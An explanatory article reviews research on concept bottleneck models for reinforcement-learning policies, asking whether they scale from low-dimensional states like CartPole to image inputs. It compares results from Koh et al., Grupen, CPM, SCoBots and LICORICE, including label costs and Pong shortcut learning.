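# Do concept-based interpretability methods scale from low-dimensional states to images?

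## What are concept-based methods, and why does the kind of input matter?

Concept-based methods explain a machine learning model's output through concepts, which are properties that a person can name and check, such as whether a door is open, where the ball is, or whether an x-ray shows a bone spur. Explaining a model through its raw inputs works poorly for images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that pixel values do not correspond to the high-level ideas that people reason with. A heat map of influential pixels marks a region of the picture, but the viewer has to guess which property of that region mattered.

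The founding work dealt with classifiers, which take one input and return one label. Agents, such as programs that play games or steer cars, are a harder case because they make a long series of choices, and each choice affects what they observe next.

### Agents, policies and a pole on a cart

Most agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning (DQN) Tutorial* (Paszke and Towers, 2017) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current situation and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new situation, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over time, called the return. A policy is the function the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It can give a single action or, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026)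 notes, a probability for each possible action. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment.

The state is the full description of the situation, and the observation is whatever part of it reaches the agent. The two can differ greatly. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Atari 2600 games, where 128 bytes of console memory determine the state completely but the player sees only the screen.

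*Cart Pole*, a widely used practice task in Gymnasium, a standard software library of such tasks, is one example. A cart runs on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent can push the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the maximum return is 500. At each step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how fast it is tipping, and which way).

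### The concept bottleneck

The best-known way to build concepts into a model is the concept bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave it that name but traces the idea to face- and animal-recognition systems from 2009. The model is split into two functions. The concept predictor g maps the input x to a list of k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps that list to the output, so the whole model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). In a policy, the output is an action, so f is an action predictor, and *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani et al., 2024) writes the policy as π(s) = f(g(s)).

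The network's three convolutional layers pick up local patterns in an image and turn it into a list of features. A linear layer turns these features into concept values. Two small layers of 64 units each then compute the action from the concept values alone.

It matters that f receives only the concepts. A designer might add a direct connection from the image to f, perhaps because the list of concepts seems too short. Koh and colleagues call this a side channel. It prevents anyone from changing one concept in isolation, since the direct connection may carry the same information. If the network instead predicts concepts as an extra output and doesn't use them to make the decision, changing a concept value has no effect on the decision.

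A drawback of a strict bottleneck is that it relies on the assumption that, once the concept values are known, the input adds no further information about the right output (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026, *What's in the Bottle?*). This assumption fails if the pole's list of concepts leaves out angular velocity. f then receives the same concept values for a pole that leans slightly right and is falling as for one that leans slightly right and is swinging back up, even though the two can call for opposite pushes. In this sense, angular velocity is a decision-relevant concept.

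This restriction lets a person correct the model without retraining it. A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the correct one, and runs f again. Suppose the pole leans 3 degrees to the right, but g predicts 3 degrees to the left, so f pushes left. Someone who looks at the scene can enter the correct angle, and f, if it has learned the task, then pushes right. A person can also set the angle to any other value to see which way f would push.

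For Koh and colleagues, an intervention changes a value inside the model and leaves the world as it was. The concept doesn't have to cause the outcome. In their example, swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted severity. However, the unit labelled "swelling" must actually track swelling. Koh and colleagues estimate this by concept accuracy, which is how well g(x) matches the true concepts, and keep it separate from task accuracy, which is how well f(g(x)) matches the true label. This separation also helps locate faults. If the model pushes the cart the wrong way, one can check whether g gave wrong values for the pole or f produced the wrong action from correct values.

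### Hard and soft values

A concept value can be hard or soft. A hard value is a definite answer, such as 1 for "the pole leans left" and 0 for "it does not". A soft value is either a probability, such as 0.8, or the logit, the unbounded score from which the network computes the probability. Soft values preserve the concept predictor's uncertainty and give f more information, but they complicate interventions because the true answer is 0 or 1, and no logit corresponds exactly to either. Koh and colleagues therefore insert an extreme but realistic logit, the 5th or 95th percentile of that unit's logits over the training data. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) includes a compromise between hard and soft values, which samples several sets of hard values using the soft values as probabilities and averages f's outputs for them.

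The pole's angle is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no concept, so it fits neither description. For concepts like this, g outputs its estimate as a number, and an intervention replaces that estimate with the measured value.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires concept labels, which are the correct concept values for given inputs. Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train the model. Below, L_C is the penalty on wrong concept values and L_Y is the penalty on wrong outputs, each summed over the training examples.

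- In independent training, g learns to minimise L_C(g(x), c), and f learns separately, from the true concept values, to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). Only in use does f receive g's estimates.
- In sequential training, g learns first and in the same way. Then f learns from g's outputs, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) while g stays fixed.
- In joint training, g and f learn together and minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c), where the number λ sets how heavily concept errors count.

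Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning because f is trained only on true concept values, but f then has to run on noisy ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise. It lets f adapt to g's usual errors, but gives g no signal from the task that could distort the concepts. Joint training deliberately removes that protection. Output errors also change g, which can improve performance but can also pull a concept away from the meaning of its name. The joint model becomes an ordinary network without concepts as λ shrinks towards zero, and approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit.

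*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the same three training regimes for policies. The main change is that a penalty derived from reward replaces L_Y, because in reinforcement learning there are no given correct actions to compare with. Ye and colleagues write the joint version as L = L_RL + λ_C L_C, where L_RL is the quantity the chosen reinforcement-learning algorithm minimises. For the pole, independent training would mean training f to balance it using the simulator's own numbers, training g separately on labelled pictures, and then connecting the two.

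### Looking for concepts in a finished model

A model has to be trained with a bottleneck from the start or retrained to add one. Other methods search a finished model for concepts by analyzing its activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute on the way to an output. Surveys such as the one by Saulières call these explanations post-hoc, in contrast to intrinsic explanations, which come from the model's own structure.

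A probe is a small model, often linear, that learns to predict a concept from those activations. To probe for the pole's angle, one would record the activations on many frames where the angle is known, then fit a function that predicts the angle from the activations.

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which use examples to define a concept. To define "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". The sensitivity of the output "zebra" to stripes is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move slightly in that direction.

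Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to specify concepts in advance. They learn to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a very large set. People or another model then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

These methods are attractive because they work on models that others have already trained, including robot and driving policies too large to rebuild around a list of concepts. But they share a limitation that Koh and colleagues raised about probes. Even if a combination of activations predicts the pole's angle well, it remains unclear how to change only the angle inside the network. This makes it hard to test whether the policy uses the angle or merely encodes it.

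### From four numbers to a picture

A concept bottleneck is close to trivial in the four-number version of the pole task. Ye and colleagues list the concepts for this task as cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity, which are the same four numbers that Gymnasium supplies, so g can copy its input. For a coarser concept such as "the pole leans left", g only needs to compare the pole angle with zero.

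A low-dimensional state here means an observation made of a few numbers whose meanings are already known. A short list of numbers is not enough. The 128 bytes of memory in an Atari game are also a fairly short list, but they come without names, and people had to reverse engineer which bytes hold the positions of which objects.

*Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the task in which the agent receives an image of 400 by 600 pixels instead of the numbers, and has the same two actions as before. The image has 240,000 pixel positions, and none of them is the angle. Two of the four concepts are not in the image at all. Hausknecht and Stone describe the same problem in Pong, where one screen shows the ball and the paddles but not which way the ball is travelling, and the right move depends on that direction. A still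 picture of the pole likewise doesn't show which way it is moving.

Standard remedies include feeding the network the last four frames together or giving it a memory that carries information from frame to frame. In Chennai Mathematical Institute's *AML2021 Lecture20 DQN for Video Games* (2021), the agent receives the difference between the current screen patch and the previous one, so that motion shows up in a single image. These methods all make the velocity recoverable, but none provides it as a named number, so g must infer it.

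A concept such as an angle can be copied without error from a low-dimensional state, but a network has to estimate it from an image. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, and the error passes to f, which takes the concepts as input. A poor run may therefore result from estimation errors rather than from the choice of concepts or from f.

A model has to learn perception from labels. These are easy to get for the pole, because the simulator that draws the picture also stores the angle. Ye and colleagues read the correct values directly from the program, as is usual in experiments that hide the state from the policy. A camera on a real car doesn't supply these values. The usual training method needs concept values for every situation the agent meets, which Ye and colleagues put at often millions or billions, far more than people can label by hand. Automatic labelling, for instance by a vision-language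 model, which takes images and text and answers in text, takes time and money for every query.

The size of g is also a difficulty. A g that copies four numbers can pass on only those numbers, but a large image network can encode extra information in its outputs. It could output 2.013 degrees when the cart is near the edge of the track and 2.011 when it is not, and f could learn to react to the last digit. A person would read both values as "about two degrees". Researchers call this leakage, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports signs of it in jointly trained classifiers.

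Finally, a classifier usually trains on a fixed collection of images, but an agent generates its own, and they change as its policy learns. Every pole run starts near the centre of the track with the pole almost upright, and an untrained policy soon lets it fall, so the early frames show toppling poles in the middle of the screen. A better policy keeps the pole up for hundreds of steps and may drift towards the edges. If all the labels went to early frames, g will have had little or no training on frames like these, and will be least reliable in the situations that a competent policy reaches. Ye and colleagues therefore train g on labelled frames from the current policy, freeze g while f improves, then collect new frames and repeat. This problem doesn't arise in the four-number version, because copying is as correct at the edge of the track as in the middle.

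### What "scaling" means here

Whether concept-based methods scale to images depends on their performance, their cost, and how trustworthy their explanations are. In the pole-balancing task, performance means whether a policy with a bottleneck can still reach a return of 500 from images. Cost depends mainly on how many frames someone has to label and the price of each label.

Trustworthiness is harder to define and involves three requirements. First, the concept should be grounded, meaning that the value in the unit named "pole angle" depends on the pole in the picture and not on another part of the scene that happens to vary with it. Second, the push should depend on the angle that this value represents, not on other information encoded in its last digits. Third, if the angle is wrong, correcting it should also correct the push.

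These questions can have different answers. A policy whose angle unit also encodes the cart's distance from the edge may balance the pole perfectly, and may do so partly because of this leak, but its stated reasons are incomplete. Cheap labels can produce a g that is accurate on average but wrong in the rare frames where a person would most want to step in. A method that works in a classifier also may not work in a policy, because a policy's errors affect its later inputs. Misreading one x-ray doesn't change the next x-ray a classifier receives, but a policy that misreads the pole's angle pushes the cart the wrong way, which changes the next frame it has to interpret.

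## How much of the early evidence came from policies that saw raw images?

Very little of the early evidence came from policies that saw raw images. Koh and colleagues worked with photographs and x-rays, but their models were classifiers. Three early designs then put concept bottlenecks into policies, but only one gave its agents pixels, which showed a small part of a grid world. Another gave them coordinates, and the third gave them lists of objects that a program read from a game's memory.

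### Knees and birds

End-to-end networks, which go from pixels to an answer without any named step in between, soon became more accurate than the bottleneck models of 2009. This gave the impression that using concepts reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues revisited whether it does, using modern image networks and two labelled image datasets.

The knee dataset has 36,369 data points. The model grades arthritis severity on a four-level scale using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour or beak shape.

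On the knee X-rays, the jointly and sequentially trained bottlenecks were at least as accurate as an ordinary network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441. They could also match the ordinary network's accuracy with far fewer training examples. On the bird photographs, the bottlenecks were less accurate. The ordinary network named the wrong species for 17.5% of the test photographs, the joint bottleneck for 19.9%, and the independent and sequential ones for about 24%. Koh and colleagues call these results comparable, which seems fair for joint training but generous for the other two methods.

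The ordinary network is an imperfect baseline, though, because it was trained without the concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that outputs the concepts alongside its answer but doesn't compute the answer from them. It got 16.2% of the birds wrong and had an error of 0.425 on the knees, so the labels help as extra training signal even without a bottleneck. Compared with this network, the joint bottleneck's error on birds is 3.7 percentage points higher, rather than 2.4, and most of its advantage on knees disappears.

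The bottlenecks predicted the concepts accurately, getting about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network's activations.

All of these labels existed before the project began. Radiologists had already graded the ten knee features, which they use to determine the severity grade, so the features were nearly sufficient to predict it. The bird photographs came with attributes, which Koh and colleagues cleaned up by majority vote within each species, though this could mislabel individual birds. An agent's designer rarely starts with such labels, and no comparable standard defines the right move in a game by a short list of named features of the screen.

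### A window of five by five cells

Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the bottleneck to policies in a workshop paper, *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2022), and reported that the resulting policies matched ordinary ones. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, contains the full account. The agents play three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. In Collaborative Cooking they carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup. In Clean Up they harvest fruit that grows only if someone cleans the river, and in Capture the Flag two teams raid each other's bases.

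These agents did see images. Each received a colour picture of the five-by-five block of grid cells around it, together with its own position and orientation as numbers. A convolutional network processed the picture, and a small separate network processed the numbers. The policy used both outputs to estimate concepts such as where the teammate is, which way it faces, whether it holds a soup, and how far the pot has cooked. It then chose an action from these estimates alone.

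Training followed the joint method and minimised L_RL + λL_C. L_RL was the loss from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. L_C was the sum of the errors on each concept, using squared error for quantities such as position and log loss for yes-or-no concepts such as "has soup". Grupen kept concept errors out of the reward because an agent could otherwise have increased its reward by avoiding situations in which the concepts are hard to predict.

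The simulator supplied a full set of labels at each of the 25 million training steps, so the experiment doesn't address what such a policy would need if people had to provide them.

Grupen trained ten policies for each of nine values of λ, from 0.01 to 10. For λ up to 0.5, the bottleneck policies collected as much reward as ordinary PPO agents with the same architecture and no concept loss. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and from 5 upwards it dropped to zero in every environment except the easiest kitchen. At such values the concept term dominates the updates to the network, so the reward barely influences what the network learns. A designer who wants very accurate concepts can therefore end up with an agent that predicts the concepts well but fails at its task.

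In the thesis, Grupen checked for leakage in Clean Up by replacing every concept estimate with the true value at every step. This removed any extra information hidden in the estimates, so the reward should have dropped sharply if the policy had been relying on it. The reward dropped slightly, so there was probably some leakage but not much, at least in this one game.

Changing concept values also showed which concepts the policies used, including two that would have been hard to guess from the list. In a kitchen with duplicate ingredients and tools, some pairs of agents divided the work and others cooked separately. Blanking out everything a policy estimated about its teammate ruined the cooperating pairs' performance but didn't harm the others. When Grupen blanked out one concept at a time in the cooperating pairs, only the teammate's orientation mattered. Policies trained without that concept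 depended instead on whether the teammate had soup.

So a policy can learn from pixels through a strict bottleneck without losing reward. However, these images were easy to interpret. Each grid cell shows an agent or one of the game's objects, so the task is closer to recognising icons than to finding a pedestrian in a street scene. The agent's own position would be hard to work out from so small a window, but the policy received it as a number.

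### Robots that received coordinates

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) introduced concept policy models (CPM) and tested them in a game of tag. One team tries to reach a goal that the other team defends, and agents can remove opponents who are close by and in front of them. Only the defenders learn. The attackers sweep in from the left, sweep in from the right, or move at random.

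The defenders observed the positions, velocities and orientations of all agents, and who had been tagged, but no images. The concepts were the angle and distance to each opponent, whether an opponent was within tagging range, which opponent to pursue, and which strategy the attackers were following. During training, a function written with expert knowledge supplied the correct concept values. The concept predictor only had to learn some geometry to get angle and distance, but it had to infer the strategy from how the attackers moved. The training objective again combined the reward with a sum of concept errors. For categorical concepts, it used a version of the error suited to rare values.

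The model had two versions. The strict one passes only concepts to the action predictor. The other adds a side channel of unnamed values and a step that reduces the correlation between those values and the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues call these versions "hard" and "soft", but the terms are unrelated to hard and soft concept values. The table gives the share of games that the defenders won. "Corrected" means that a program replaced wrong concept values with true ones at every step.

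| Model | 2 against 2 | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 | Real robots, 2 against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 19% | 16% | 31% | 35% |
| With side channel | 51% | 55% | 32% | 10% |
| With side channel, corrected | 55% | 57% | 40% | 0% |
| Strict bottleneck | 83% | 74% | 78% | 25% |
| Strict bottleneck, corrected | 84% | 80% | 86% | 95% |

In simulation the strict bottleneck outperformed the ordinary policy by a wide margin, which seems more favorable than what Koh and colleagues found for classifiers, but the ordinary policy was a weak baseline. It had settled into driving in circles while tagging constantly, whatever the opponents did. It also learned only from the reward, while the concept models received expert labels as well. The result shows that good labels can make training succeed when it would otherwise stall. It is weaker evidence about how much a bottleneck hurts performance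 when the ordinary policy works.

The model with the side channel did poorly simply because it had no concepts for angle and distance. A strict model without those concepts won only 23% of its games with two players a side, so the side channel partly made up for their absence.

The games with real robots show that numeric input doesn't guarantee accurate concept values. The policies were moved from the simulator to four small wheeled robots without further training. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' coordinates, so the policy still had no camera images to process. The strict model's mean squared error nevertheless rose from 0.10 to 3.48 for the angle to an opponent, and from 0.11 to 0.81 for distance. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real robots move. The action predictor transferred much better. When given the true concept values, the same policy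 won 95% of its games instead of 25%.

Each of these percentages comes from 20 games, so the comparison is between 19 wins and 5. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but some of the smaller ones aren't. For example, correcting only angle and distance gave 16 wins (80%), while correcting range and target as well gave 12 (60%). Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop to a side effect on the predicted strategy, but chance could account for it.

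Zabounidis and colleagues expected the approach to carry over to images, but wrote that this "remains an open question". Ye and colleagues later reran CPM on images.

### Atari games without the screen

Atari games seem a natural place to look for policies that saw raw images, since agents usually play them from the screen. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues chose nine of these games for their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots).

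A SCoBot's object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, each with its class, current and previous position, size, colour and sometimes orientation. Fixed formulas then use this list to compute values such as the distance between two objects along each axis or the speed of one object. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose an action from these values. Finally, an algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on single numbers. In *Skiing*, one path through the tree ends in "right" because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

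The relations matter mostly for the tree. Checking whether the paddle is above the ball requires subtracting one height from the other. A network can learn to do that, but a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate it with many tests. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the network version did noticeably worse on one game out of nine, and the trees did worse on six.

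All agents trained for 20 million frames with three random seeds per game, and the scores below are averages over those seeds. The baselines were convolutional networks that learned from the screen with the same algorithm, PPO. In the guided version of SCoBots, a person first removed the concepts that seemed unimportant and, in some games, added a reward. "v5" and "v4" are versions of the game software, explained below the table.

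| Game | SCoBots, unguided (v5) | SCoBots, guided (v5) | Convolutional agent (v5) | Convolutional agent (v4) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 100 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
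| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as the convolutional agents on all nine games. The unguided column is the fairer comparison because it involves no extra reward. There, SCoBots score higher on seven games, the same on *Skiing* and slightly lower on *Freeway*. With three seeds, several of these leads are within the noise. On *Bowling*, for example, the lead is about 4 points, with a spread of about 40 on either side. The leads are clearer on *Asterix*, *Boxing* and *Kangaroo*.

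The guided agent's large gain on *Skiing* comes with an added reward for speed and for approaching the flags. In *Kangaroo*, the aim is to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the guided agents then completed the level, which neither the convolutional agents nor the unguided SCoBots did. These results suggest that concepts are useful for writing rewards, but they don't show that an agent with a concept bottleneck plays better than a convolutional agent trained with the same reward.

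The software version matters even more. In v5, the game ignores the agent's new choice a quarter of the time and repeats the last action. The v4 runs don't do this, and they also clip the rewards during training, which the v5 runs do not. Delfosse and colleagues describe the convolutional agents as slightly worse on v5 overall, but on *Kangaroo* their score falls from 13,297 on v4 to 790 on v5. On *Asterix*, the convolutional agents score about twice as much on v4 as SCoBots do on v5. The table has no SCoBots scores for v4, so it supports "on par" only for v5, where the convolutional agents do unusually badly on some games.

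None of this tests perception, because the main experiments assume an already trained object extractor and use OCAtari, a software package, in its place. OCAtari reads the objects and their positions from the console's memory instead of the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues call it quasi-perfect. In effect, the SCoBots received a low-dimensional state, while the convolutional agents had to find the ball, the paddles and the monkeys in the pixels. Guided SCoBots also trained faster, in about 7.5 hours on average against 10.8 for the convolutional agents, but the SCoBots' time leaves out the work of building an extractor and running it on every frame.

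Delfosse and colleagues separately tested imperfect extraction. They made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and shifted positions at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. They based these figures on the errors of an existing detector. Agents trained with this noise reached similar scores on every game except *Kangaroo*, where they did noticeably worse.

That result is encouraging, within limits. A paddle in Pong is 16 pixels tall, so an error of 3 pixels seldom matters much, and small random errors tend to even out over a few frames. A real extractor also makes systematic mistakes, which averaging won't remove. It might lose the ball every time the ball crosses a particular line, or confuse two kinds of enemy whenever they overlap. The test also covered only the network version of SCoBots, not the decision trees that make the agent readable. Delfosse and colleagues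 cite earlier work in which scores dropped when a learned extractor replaced OCAtari after training. Later work did better by training the agent with the learned extractor already in place.

### The paddle in Pong

In this early work, an agent with correct concepts still played Pong in a surprising way. Each player in Pong uses a paddle to try to hit a ball past the other. When Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot, they found that it largely ignored the ball and chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of its opponent's.

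This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers, which may make the paddle's position more reliable to follow.

They then hid the opponent, which went on playing invisibly, and both the SCoBots and the convolutional agents fell to the level of random play. Agents that learned from pixels had picked up the same shortcut, so the concept bottleneck hadn't caused the problem. The usual tools hadn't revealed it. Heat maps of the convolutional agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks like sensible play.

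To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the new agents played well both with and without a visible opponent. They scored 17.5 in the normal game, against 17.2 for the unguided agents, so the shortcut hadn't been necessary. No equally direct fix exists for a convolutional network, because no single input represents the opponent's paddle.

The repair relied on OCAtari, however, which reads the ball's position from memory regardless of what the paddle does. If the concept predictor has to learn from pixels, removing the paddle from the list may not be enough. The paddle is still on the screen, and its height almost always matches the ball's, so the network could learn to estimate "ball height" from the paddle. The tree would then appear to follow the ball, but the agent would still fail as soon as the opponent disappeared.

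## Can a policy learn from raw images through a concept bottleneck, and how many labels does it need?

A policy can learn from raw images through a strict concept bottleneck, at least in simple games. Ye and colleagues trained such policies on five games, and the policies scored about as well as ones that received the true concept values. Each game needed labels for 300 to 5,000 frames.

Zabounidis and colleagues left open whether their concept policy models (CPM) would work with images instead of coordinates. Ye and colleagues tested this by rebuilding CPM for a single agent that sees images and giving it correct concept values for every training frame. It reached between 97% and 100% of the reward ceiling in all five games, and its concept predictions were almost perfect. Images of this kind are therefore no great obstacle when labels take no effort to obtain. But CPM used between 1 and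 15 million labelled frames per game, which in practice only a simulator can supply.

### How LICORICE chooses frames to label

Ye and colleagues call their own method LICORICE, short for label-efficient interpretable concept-based reinforcement learning. The designer sets a budget of B labelled frames and a number of iterations M, and each iteration spends B/M of the labels. In PixelCartPole, the image version of the pole task, B is 500 and M is 4, so each iteration pays for 125 labelled frames. One iteration goes like this:

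1. The current policy plays. The program keeps each frame with a probability of 2%, until it has 1,250 unlabelled frames, or ten for every label it can afford.
2. The program trains five separate concept predictors from scratch on all the labelled frames so far, and measures how much their predictions differ on each unlabelled frame.
3. It requests labels for the 20 frames with the largest disagreement and returns to step 2, until the 125 labels are gone.
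4. The policy's own concept predictor g continues its training on the labelled frames from all iterations.
5. The action predictor f then learns from the reward with PPO while g stays fixed. The improved policy plays in the next iteration.

Step 1 thins out near-identical frames, because labeling two consecutive pictures of a pole adds very little over labeling one. At a rate of 2%, the kept frames are about 50 steps apart on average, so collecting 1,250 of them takes roughly 62,500 steps of play.

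The disagreement measure depends on the type of concept. For a concept with separate categories, it is

α(s) = 1 − max_c (1/N) Σᵢ [g̃ᵢ(s) = c],

where N is the number of predictors, g̃ᵢ(s) is the prediction of the i-th one for frame s, and the square bracket equals 1 if that prediction is category c and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the share of predictors that depart from the most common answer. If three of the five predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", α is 0.4, and if all five agree it is 0. For a concept that is a quantity, the measure is the variance of the predictions,

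α(s) = (1/(N−1)) Σᵢ (g̃ᵢ(s) − μ(s))²,

where μ(s) is their mean. Five estimates of the pole's angle of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 degrees have a variance of 1. Ye and colleagues also tried an entropy-based measure in one game, and it made essentially no difference.

A measure of disagreement can't detect an error that all five predictors share. If all five had learned to estimate the ball's height in Pong from the opponent's paddle, they would agree even in frames where the paddle wasn't level with the ball, and labeling those frames would seem unnecessary.

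The method is iterative because labels gathered under a random policy, though still correct, describe situations that the agent soon stops encountering, such as the early frames of toppling poles. Since f receives only g's estimates, it cannot compensate when they become unreliable.

In the terms used earlier for classifiers, LICORICE repeats sequential training several times, whereas CPM trains jointly. In LICORICE, the reward never changes g, so it can't make g's output for a concept stop matching the concept's name. For categorical concepts, f also receives only the most probable category, as a hard value.

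Boxing and Pong needed an extra step because, over many iterations, f can retain behaviour it learned when the concept estimates were still poor. In the last iteration, Ye and colleagues train a second action predictor from scratch. They use the PPO loss plus a small penalty (weight 0.01) on the difference between its action probabilities and those of the existing policy. The penalty keeps the new policy close to situations for which g has labelled examples.

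### Five games and their concepts

PixelCartPole uses the four familiar quantities as concepts. DoorKey and DynamicObstacles come from Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a four-by-four grid. Its twelve concepts are the positions of the agent, key and door (two coordinates each), the agent's direction, whether the door is open, and whether the agent can move in each of the four directions. DynamicObstacles has a three-by-three grid with two moving balls to avoid, and its eleven concepts are similar.

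The other two are Atari games. The eight concepts in Boxing are the coordinates of both boxers in two consecutive frames, and each coordinate has 160 or 210 possible values. Pong has seven: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and the velocity, acceleration and jerk of the agent's paddle. (Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.)

Ye and colleagues knew of no earlier method for saving labels in this setting, so they built three baselines with the same label budgets. Sequential-Q labels the first B frames the agent meets. Disagreement-Q also uses all its labels at the start but picks frames by the disagreement measure. Random-Q labels frames at random times. The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds, with 100 test episodes for each trained policy. Rewards are fractions of a ceiling, the reward of a PPO policy trained on the true concept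 values.

| Game | Labelled frames, LICORICE | Labelled frames, CPM | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best budgeted baseline | Concept error, LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 4 million | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

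Concept error is the mean squared error in PixelCartPole and the share of wrong values in the other environments. In Boxing, a predicted coordinate is right if it is within 5 pixels of the true one, but in Pong the predicted category must match exactly.

LICORICE beats the baselines clearly in PixelCartPole and by a smaller margin in DoorKey. In the other three games, at least one baseline comes close to LICORICE's reward, though in Boxing and Pong the baselines make far more concept errors. The baselines are also easier to beat than their names suggest, because all three in effect label early frames. In PixelCartPole, for example, Random-Q labels 2% of the frames it encounters, so its 500 labels would run out after about 25,000 of the 4 million training steps.

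### Reward and concept accuracy can come apart

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer labels. In PixelCartPole, the reward was 0.28 with 300 labelled frames, 0.77 with 400 and 1.00 with 500. They suspect that concept errors matter more in this game than in others. This seems plausible because a policy that misjudges how fast the pole is falling has little time to recover.

In Pong, by contrast, the policy reaches 99% of the ceiling with only 1,000 labelled frames, although 65% of its concept values are wrong. The full budget of 5,000 frames reduces the share of wrong values to 24%, with large variation between runs (standard deviation 0.16), and leaves the reward almost unchanged. Many of the wrong values may be near misses, which have little effect on the reward when the paddle is much taller than the error. A high reward is therefore not evidence that the policy's concept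 values for the ball and paddle are accurate.

Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that they reduce the number of labels without reducing performance. This is true relative to the reward ceiling, which is the score of a policy that works from the same concepts and always has their correct values. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network working from the same images. That omission hardly matters for PixelCartPole and Pong, where the ceiling is the maximum score of the game. In Boxing the ceiling is 86 out of 100, and agents that learn from the screen have scored about 90 elsewhere, under somewhat different conditions, so the bottleneck may lower the score by a few points there.

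Ye and colleagues set the label budgets by raising each one until LICORICE reached 99% of the ceiling, and in Pong they continued until the concept error fell below 0.25. For each budget, they also picked the number of iterations that gave the best combination of reward and concept error. A team that had to pay for its labels would have to buy more of them to run this search, because a different setting leads to different policies and different frames to label. The 500 frames for PixelCartPole cover only one run with the right settings already known. The remaining settings don't seem to need much tuning. In DynamicObstacles, the reward stayed between 96% and 99.5% of the ceiling when they varied the number of predictors, the acceptance rate and the number of candidate frames.

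### Which parts of the method matter

Ye and colleagues removed the parts one at a time in four of the games to find out what each contributes. Each cell shows the reward, with the concept error in brackets.

| Game | Full method | One iteration only | No thinning of frames | No selection by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 1.00 (0.02) | 0.53 (0.08) | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.02) |
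| DoorKey | 0.99 (0.05) | 0.99 (0.09) | 0.78 (0.20) | 0.82 (0.16) |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.99 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.00) | 0.58 (0.00) |
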